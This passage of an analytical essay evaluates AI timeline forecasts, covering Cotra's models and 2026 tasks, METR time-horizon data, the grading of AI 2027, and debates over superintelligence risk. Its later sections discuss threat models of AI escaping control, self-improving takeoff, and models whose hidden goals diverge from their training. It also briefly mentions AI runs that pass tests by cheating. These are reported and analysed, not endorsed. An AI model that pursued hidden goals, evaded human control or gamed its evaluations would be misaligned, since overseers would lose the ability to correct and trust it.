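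*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three newer estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months. They don't all measure the same thing, since one is inferred from the prices companies charge, but all three are much shorter than two to three years.

The simplified example shows how much this one number matters when everything else stays the same:

| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | Gain each year | Year in which training becomes affordable |
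| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | 32% | 2040 |
| 16 months (the AlexNet study) | 68% | 2036 |
| 7.6 months (the rate in Crox's review) | 200% | 2030 |

So even if Cotra had used the study's figure without adjusting it, she would have corrected less than half of the error. When Crox put the newer data into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander concludes that Cotra was right about almost everything except one parameter, and that this one error ruined the forecast. He notes that 2030 "matches the current vibes". That agreement is a weak test, because many people formed their opinions by looking at the same trends in computation. The data do show that 2052 doesn't follow from Cotra's own method, but AGI hasn't arrived, so no outcome yet shows that 2030 is a better answer.

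A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found a further problem, which Alexander repeats in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how efficient a machine would be compared with a brain by looking at how human designs generally compare with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so it is unclear why the gains from better algorithms should be counted from 2020. In the simplified example, counting from 2000 would reduce the requirement 256-fold at Cotra's rate of progress and more than a billionfold at the newer rate. Correcting the rate therefore makes this problem worse, and the 2030 date is less reliable than it looks.

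In the retrospective, Yudkowsky's conclusion holds up better than his reasons. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and opinion has moved toward his view. But he also expected a new approach to overtake the kind of deep learning her model described, and Alexander thinks this hasn't happened. The nearest candidate is the change in 2024, when companies began training models to do much more computation before answering. Alexander considers it too small to count, but someone could reasonably argue that it was the kind of shift Cotra's model left out. The question can't be settled because nobody specified in advance what would count as a new approach.

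### Testing the inputs before the event

Cotra's model shows how to test part of a long-range forecast decades early. The forecaster calculates the date from several quantities and predicts the value of each in one, two and five years. Other people then measure those quantities and rerun the model with the results. At 30% a year, algorithms should have become 1.7 times as efficient after two years, compared with nine times at the rate in Crox's review. Even rough measurements from 2022 could have revealed an error of that size.

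The model would have been easier to test if Cotra had given a range for every input. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who correctly guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, objected that she had used single values for some of the most important quantities. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have spread the probability over more dates and made it clear to readers which input to debate.

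Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions routinely compare models like this one with outcomes, as happens in climate science and economics. Such checks would also help with a worry raised by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, who suggested that if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Anyone can compare her inputs with the data, but the worry is otherwise very hard to resolve because nobody can observe what she would have done. As evidence, the commenter noted that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as general opinion, although she attributed this mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little room to choose. The commenter answered that the 2022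 revision had found about five other ways to shorten the timeline.

However, correct inputs can't establish the premise that connects them to the forecast, which is that a system will become transformative after a certain amount of training. Prices and spending show only when a given amount of training becomes affordable. The required amount is much harder to observe, because a model that isn't transformative shows only that its own training wasn't enough. Alexander thinks AI's success at tasks lasting minutes or hours has already ruled out the shortest horizon, but he adds that dropping the less plausible anchors barely changes the median.

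### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra's more recent forecasts don't depend on a theory of how much computation AGI needs. She practised on the AI Digest survey for 2025, where she slightly overestimated results on most benchmarks but predicted revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. In January 2026, she published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

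Her numerical forecasts included combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December, and an AI score of about 80% on FrontierMath. Both now look low compared with the results in Todd's scorecard. Her forecast of the time horizon looked too low by March.

The others were tasks in five categories. In each category, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by 31 December and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored them early, on 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The table gives the verdicts she posted on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

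| Category | About 80% | August verdict | About 20% | August verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game play | Play *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategic card game, about as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
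| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film with at least two characters from a one-paragraph prompt | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel, a simple story game with choices, from a one-paragraph prompt | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that beats or matches a named favourite | Not done |
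| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad result was the easiest to score, because several systems got full marks in July. *Pokémon* took more interpretation. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months, and in June Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from a ten-year-old's time. She added that Fable had probably used much less computation than a child's brain would, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. The 2020 model started from the same estimate, which is just as uncertain here, but the verdict doesn't depend on it.

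For the hard game, the January post compared AI with a top player, and the August post compared it with a top player who had practised for 50 hours. The systems tested clearly fell well short of both. One project built its software specially for *Slay the Spire 2*, but its agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

### The birthday party and the publishable paper

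By August, AI agents could separately handle the emails, guest list, budget and cake for a child's birthday party, but Cotra could find no example of an agent planning a whole party. She leaned towards Sol's view that it probably hadn't happened, rather than Fable's view that someone had probably done it without publishing it. She also thought an agent might manage it if someone spent more money and effort on the setup than a child's party would justify.

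Under her January rules, Cotra would rely on the judgement of friends who understood AI well where a task was hard to test directly, so the lack of a public example doesn't decide the matter. The rules also allowed the AI a budget comparable to what a person would charge for the same work. If an agent could do the job only at several times the cost of a party planner, the task should count as not done. Somebody could settle this with a test that costs about as much as a few parties, and the result would be better evidence than the opinions of two models.

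The mathematics task is ambiguous because it combines discovering something with writing it up. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and software had checked them. Cotra concluded that AI could now do the task, but several people who replied to her post on X doubted that an agent could explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. She decided that AI had met the forecast "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, which makes the mathematical part very hard to dispute. But the January wording was "write a paper" and "from scratch", and forecasters have some freedom to choose the result if they decide later what they meant.

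The visual novel raises a similar problem. Fable and Sol both cited games on sale that are advertised by their makers as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that most of these makers had given the AI far more than one paragraph of guidance, but she thought a good agent could probably succeed with only one paragraph. For the short film, Fable at first said that AI had already succeeded. When Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She expected AI to succeed at this task by the end of the year, and thought in hindsight that she had made the two film tasks too similar in difficulty.

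These judgements matter because there are only ten tasks. If the visual novel counts as done, Cotra's Brier score in August was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on how the party, the short film and the paper are judged. A score of 0.04 would be excellent, while 0.22 is only slightly better than answering 50% to everything. The August score is still her latest, but it is provisional because AI has until the end of the year to complete the remaining tasks.

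Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on track. The ten probabilities can't confirm that figure because they don't cover when in the year AI should manage each task. It wouldn't be very surprising if AI managed all five of the easier tasks by December. If the tasks were independent, her forecasts implied a 33% chance of that and a 67% chance that AI would manage at least one of the harder ones.

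### Tasks that are easy to specify

Cotra warns that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. She doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that when people can state exactly what counts as success, as with an Olympiad problem, developers can often check a model's attempts automatically and train it on the results. A wedding is harder to specify because it has many requirements that nobody writes down, such as which relatives shouldn't sit together, and the couple may not know what they want until they see it.

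Her results fit this explanation. AI did best in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, and it was nowhere near able to organise a wedding. The explanation also fits Redwood Research's finding that AI can often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check. Five categories are too few to prove it, and organising a wedding is also a bigger job than any of the others.

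If Cotra is right, the bias affects most of the evidence about AI forecasts, not just her own list. Forecasters need clear resolution criteria, so they tend to ask about tasks where success is easy to measure, and AI will tend to master those before the rest of what people do at work. A forecaster could be right about every benchmark and still expect AGI too soon. Adding vaguer tasks reduces the bias but makes scoring harder. The birthday party was one of the vaguer tasks on Cotra's list, and seven months later she couldn't say whether AI could do it.

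### Why the extreme outcomes don't move in step

The January post also gave probabilities for four much more extreme events by the end of 2026.

| Event | Meaning | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-full automation of AI research | The leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress | 10% |
| AI that beats top experts | One system achieves ambitious goals in any field better than the leading human expert, at similar cost | 5% |
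| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems and their machines could maintain themselves and keep growing if all humans died | 2.5% |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and even the US military couldn't stop them | 0.5% |

Cotra wrote in August that even if AI is reaching milestones 50% faster than expected, she shouldn't necessarily raise each of these probabilities mechanically by half. The milestones were of a kind that favours AI, and people she respects had told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish, so the starting figures may have been too high.

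A more general reason is that the size of the change should depend on the likelihood ratio. If the early results were 1.3 times as likely if AI research was about to be automated as if it wasn't, the 10% would rise to about 13%. For self-sufficient AI the ratio should be closer to 1, because solving an Olympiad problem is very weak evidence about whether robots can run mines, power stations and chip factories.

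However, the chance of automated research in 2026 falls as the year passes without it. If Cotra's 10% chance had been spread evenly over the year, about 4% would have remained on 13 August. She would expect more of the chance to fall late in the year, as AI improves, so the reduction should be smaller. But her main route to AI that beats top experts began with automated research in the middle of 2026, leaving several months for rapid improvement. Each month without automation made that route less likely, however well AI did at *Pokémon*. In August, she still thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could happen before the end of the year.

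By then she had also started using a different threshold for automated research, which she calls *parity*. A company reaches parity when losing all its human technical staff would slow its progress less than losing its AI agents. Cotra thinks companies will reach it at about the same time as the January milestone, but it could come well before. If losing the people would slow a company's progress by 80% and losing the AI would slow it by 90%, the company has reached parity but is still far from meeting the 25% limit she set in January.

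## The AI 2027 scenario and the trend in task length

Cotra's January 2026 forecasts included one for the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, where she now works, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

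The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from unreliable assistants to superintelligence in under three years. More than half of that period has passed, so people can compare the trend in task length and much of the scenario with what has happened.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

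1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate if METR has no reliable human times.
3. It runs an AI model six times on each task and checks for runs that passed by cheating.
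4. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The chance is 80% when *t* equals *h* × 4^(−1/*k*). If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes.

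Those are roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for it and two slightly older models:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

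Between December and February, the best 50% horizon in this table doubled, but the 80% horizon barely changed. People can therefore cite the 50% horizon to argue that AI is advancing rapidly, or the 80% horizon to argue that it is still unreliable.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours, because the people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and most jobs have vaguer instructions and no automatic marking. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. Even on METR's own tasks, length explains only part of the difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks of roughly that length, it solved about a third every time, another third never and the rest sometimes.

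### Three doubling times

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and reported the doubling time over three periods. At that point the longest measured horizon was about five hours. If a doubling takes *d* days, then

horizon at the end of 2026 = 5 hours × 2^(365/*d*)

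| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours |

The choice of starting year therefore changes the forecast almost fivefold. The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend line steeper.

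The recent acceleration probably isn't just a product of METR's tasks, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

Cotra's median forecast for task length at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She had started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate a little in case the faster trend was real.

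### When the tasks run out

By early March, ten months before the deadline, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low. But the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 6.5 to 9 hours that the three trends above would have predicted for a model released at that time. The estimate alone was not enough to show that progress had sped up.

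Cotra relied more on the individual results. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler and a web browser, which were imperfect but would take a person weeks or months to write. Her new guess for the end of the year was a task length of more than 100 hours, if it could be measured.

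A curve can locate the 50% point only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Suppose a model solves everything in a set whose longest task takes 30 hours. The results would look the same whether its horizon was 60 hours or 6,000. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1, so the test can no longer show whether a forecaster who expected steady growth or one who expected explosive growth was right.

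METR's measurements reached this point in 2026. In January it had actual human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of older models by less. Since May it has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, a range that includes Cotra's median of 24 hours.

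Models have also approached the limit of what other tests can measure. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, and its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, close to the top of the test's scale. The forecast was clearly too low, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

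METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they double.

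An error that affects long tasks differently from short ones would change the slope of the trend line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and count equally on a straight line through the doublings.

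Cotra raised a more basic doubt about whether any very long tasks are more than collections of shorter ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. But most software projects that take a person a year can also be divided into smaller pieces, and teams routinely do this. If AI agents can do two-week tasks reliably and manage one another well, they might be able to work on projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. If it did work, agents with a 1,000-hour horizon could do little more than agents with a 100-hour horizon.

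METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

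The day after, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performs inside the companies. The extrapolation predicted that on 1 September the best models would complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

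The gap is partly due to method. METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which is a conversion from Epoch AI's general index of ability. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam also considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. This could matter a great deal, because if a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no system would have an 80% horizon. But even a much smaller gap would be a good reason not to read METR's graph as a forecast of what AI can do in an office.

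### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* tells a story with specific dates and numbers, which makes it unusually easy to check. But a story isn't the same as a forecast, because each added detail makes the whole less likely. A scenario can therefore get many details wrong and still be a good guide to the general direction.

| In the scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, but few people use them | Correct |
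| Coding agents begin to work like employees in 2025, taking instructions through workplace chat | Mostly correct, but with little use through chat |
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| AI companies reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI had reached it by October 2025 |
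| AI makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast by about April 2027 | About November 2026, on one reading of METR's evidence |

The last row matters most for the rest of the scenario. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. This depends on automated research continuing to accelerate instead of running into limits such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

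The statements about 2025 hardly test that premise. Someone who thought AI would stall at the level of a good programmer could also have expected higher benchmark scores, more revenue and clumsy personal assistants.

### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, gave each numerical prediction a *pace multiplier*, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion in April 2025 and reached $500 billion about six months later. In the scenario, that rise took two months, so the multiplier is about a third.

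In February 2026 they put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. Progress in fixing software was surprisingly slow, and revenue was slightly ahead. Computing power was mostly on schedule, though they doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. By July, further data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

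How they averaged mattered about as much as the new data. The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% in February, and the median prediction was 84%. They explained why they preferred the lower figure, so it is hard to accuse them of flattering themselves the way Simon and Kurzweil did.

In the scenario, the takeoff lasts all of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario appeared 21 months before January 2027, and 21 months of predicted progress would take about 32 months (21/0.65) at the slower pace, so the takeoff would start in December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

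The scenario's grade for the 80% time horizon depends on which prediction is used, because the curve graphed in its supporting material didn't match the model that was supposed to have produced it. Progress by early 2026 was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the actual model, but 0.66 times the pace shown by the curve that readers saw.

Readers had already used the published curve as a test. In August 2025, commenters on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve showed four hours by the end of the year. One called this strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential growth. GPT-5.2 reached about 66 minutes that December, far below the four hours on the curve.

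The fair figure for a track record is 0.66, because it grades the prediction that people published and others could act on. For judging the theory behind the graph, 1.04 is more informative, since a plotting error is not evidence about AI. The theory gets less credit, though, than it would have if the correct curve had been public from the start.

The multiplier has its own weakness, because it can describe any outcome as the scenario running slowly. At a pace of 10%, the takeoff would be decades away, and most people would say the scenario was wrong. AI 2027 would need to state the pace at which the scenario counts as wrong.

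### Later, then earlier again

| Date | What the authors expected |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025, in the scenario | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence, during 2027 |
| February 2026 | Median for full automation of coding: 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Median for an Automated Coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
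| November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reduced their reliance on time horizons. They said it was unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Their preferred replacement was the speedup that AI gives programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that this speedup was 2x and that the excess over 1x was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would need about 20x. At that rate, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

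They also tried a method based on revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust, but they abandoned it less than three months later.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP's summary (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. The chance of this had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

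So the same estimate supports the 2025 scenario but counts against its authors' later model. If a rival forecast had put the chance of such an acceleration at 20%, the result would favour that forecast over the model by at least five to one.

The new forecast also rests on evidence that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues support the new dates with several extrapolations, most of which point to 2027. But many of these use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is no more reassuring than the agreement in August was.

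Anyone who uses Bayes' rule has to change their mind when the evidence changes, so forecasters aren't at fault merely for moving their dates, though people often mock them for it. Predictable changes are suspicious, because a forecaster who expects to postpone the date again next year should postpone it now. If a forecaster says for thirty years that AGI is ten years away, they either aren't learning or don't believe the number.

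The AI Futures Project does fairly well by this standard. It has moved its dates in both directions, named the evidence that led it to do so, and said how badly its model had done. Its November forecast is also riskier than the one it replaced, because the deadline is only about a year away. In August, Lifland's range was so wide that it left a 10% chance of an Automated Coder arriving after October 2070.

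The deadline, however, assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the forecasters are calling for a slowdown. If companies slow down a little in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, the forecasters and their critics will both be able to claim that they were right. The forecasters could remove most of this ambiguity now by saying how long a delay would cancel the forecast.

### From faster research to superintelligence

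METR's finding bears on the takeoff more directly than any of the 2025 predictions did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned backwards from it to how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers:

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If algorithms alone caused the doubling, they must be improving roughly two to three times as fast as before.
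2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, the increase in labour must be the square of the speedup, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times in all.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Earlier in the year, a METR study measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times among programmers, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's internal survey in April gave a figure of 4.

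Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that this extrapolation combines. Davidson thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating up to superintelligence. That continued acceleration depends on whether improvements in AI produce enough further improvements to speed up progress even with a fixed amount of computing power.

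METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is some evidence against an early limit, but a limit that appears only once research is fully automated wouldn't be visible yet.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known alternative to the scenario in the same month. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which are normal technologies even though they transformed society. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

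The most recent statement of the view is from 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI capabilities, will limit how fast it transforms society. They want to reform institutions rather than discard them, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

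Kapoor and colleagues place views of AI on two scales: how seriously people take its potential, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. They put themselves high on both. In their account, people who are high on the first and low on the second believe that a superintelligence would simply remove the bottlenecks, and this group includes many heads of AI companies.

They also want better evidence about whether AI will improve itself and about what slows its spread. When METR's update appeared ten days later, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the poor results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

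This view needs the same scrutiny as the scenario. If its supporters accept every new ability and add that society will take time to adjust, no benchmark can count against them. That is legitimate, because their main claim is about society, but they have to say how slow the adjustment will be and what would show that the bottlenecks had failed. Without a number, their claim is as hard to refute as Simon and Newell's prediction about the "visible future".

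### Which observations would divide them

From what each side has written, one can work out roughly how it would react to various results.

| Observation | Writers of *AI 2027* | Supporters of the normal technology view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores keep rising on tasks that a program can mark | Expected | Expected |
| AI still does poorly on open-ended work in late 2026 | Compatible | Expected |
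| The best models catch up with people on judgement within a year | Expected | Surprising |
| AI can replace a leading company's researchers by the end of 2027 | Likely | Possible, but not proof that superintelligence is near |
| AI progress then keeps accelerating for a year without more computing power | Expected | Surprising |
| Ordinary firms take many years to reorganise around AI that could do most of their work | Surprising if superintelligence exists | Expected |

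The first row gets most of the public attention, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The third row is probably the most useful for the coming year, because METR already has tasks of the right kind and could run them on each new model. The last row may take too long, and a firm might also hold back because the AI isn't good enough, which would look much the same from outside.

Sarma and colleagues suggested early in 2026 that governments choose such triggers in advance. Their examples were AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should lead people planning for a distant AGI to revise their assumptions. AI has arguably met the first trigger for projects with very precise specifications, like the C compiler, so the term "software projects" needs resolution criteria too.

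Lifland and colleagues have also made a forecast that can soon be tested. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If their forecast is taken as 50% and a critic's is 10%, the arrival of such an AI by the end of 2027 would favour them by 5 to 1. If it didn't arrive, the result would favour the critic by 1.8 to 1, provided that no deliberate slowdown interfered. Neither ratio is decisive, but both are far more informative than the 1.03 available from the tournament's question about extinction, which also requires waiting until 2100.

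## The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone and the demand for early predictions

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim about a superintelligence trained with methods like today's. The claim includes no date, so it could be true even if every current forecast of AGI turned out to be decades too early. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, and want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

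The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can train an AI to behave well, but they can't predict or control what it will end up wanting.
2. What it wants is very unlikely to match what people want.
3. An AI much more capable than people would get its way, and everyone would die as a side effect.
4. Developers can test safety methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. The methods then have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough.

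The first two steps are the most disputed. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" however its developers trained it (quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They support this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and nobody could have predicted from this that people would love ice cream. They expect similar surprises from *gradient descent*, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments.

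### Why the direct test comes too late

The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because a superintelligence existing alongside living people would contradict it. But testing the claim requires building a superintelligence. If the claim is true, nobody will survive to record the result, and if governments ban superintelligence, the claim will remain untested.

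Even a good outcome might not settle the argument quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to dragons that somebody is trying to enslave. They say it hardly matters how fast the dragons grow, because once fully grown they will turn on their owners. If people were still alive five years after the first superintelligence, the book might therefore be wrong, or the AI might not yet be capable enough to kill them. To rule out the second explanation, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say how capable the AI must be, and how long people must survive, for the book to be refuted.

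### The demand for earlier evidence

Any evidence that arrives before superintelligence is built has to come from weaker systems. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company working to automate labour, think Yudkowsky and Soares's book fails to provide such evidence. They ask for a theory of training that has passed some test on existing systems, though they say it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence.

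Barnett and colleagues also think that everyday experience counts against the book. Millions of people use AI in situations that never came up in training, often giving it new tools, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about what an AI wants, since its developers trained it repeatedly until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

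The cookie example works because we know from long experience of people that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could take over if they tried. The example still shows that the mere possibility of hidden motives isn't a reason to believe in them, and Yudkowsky and Soares need more than that possibility to justify their confidence.

### Six cases of bad behaviour

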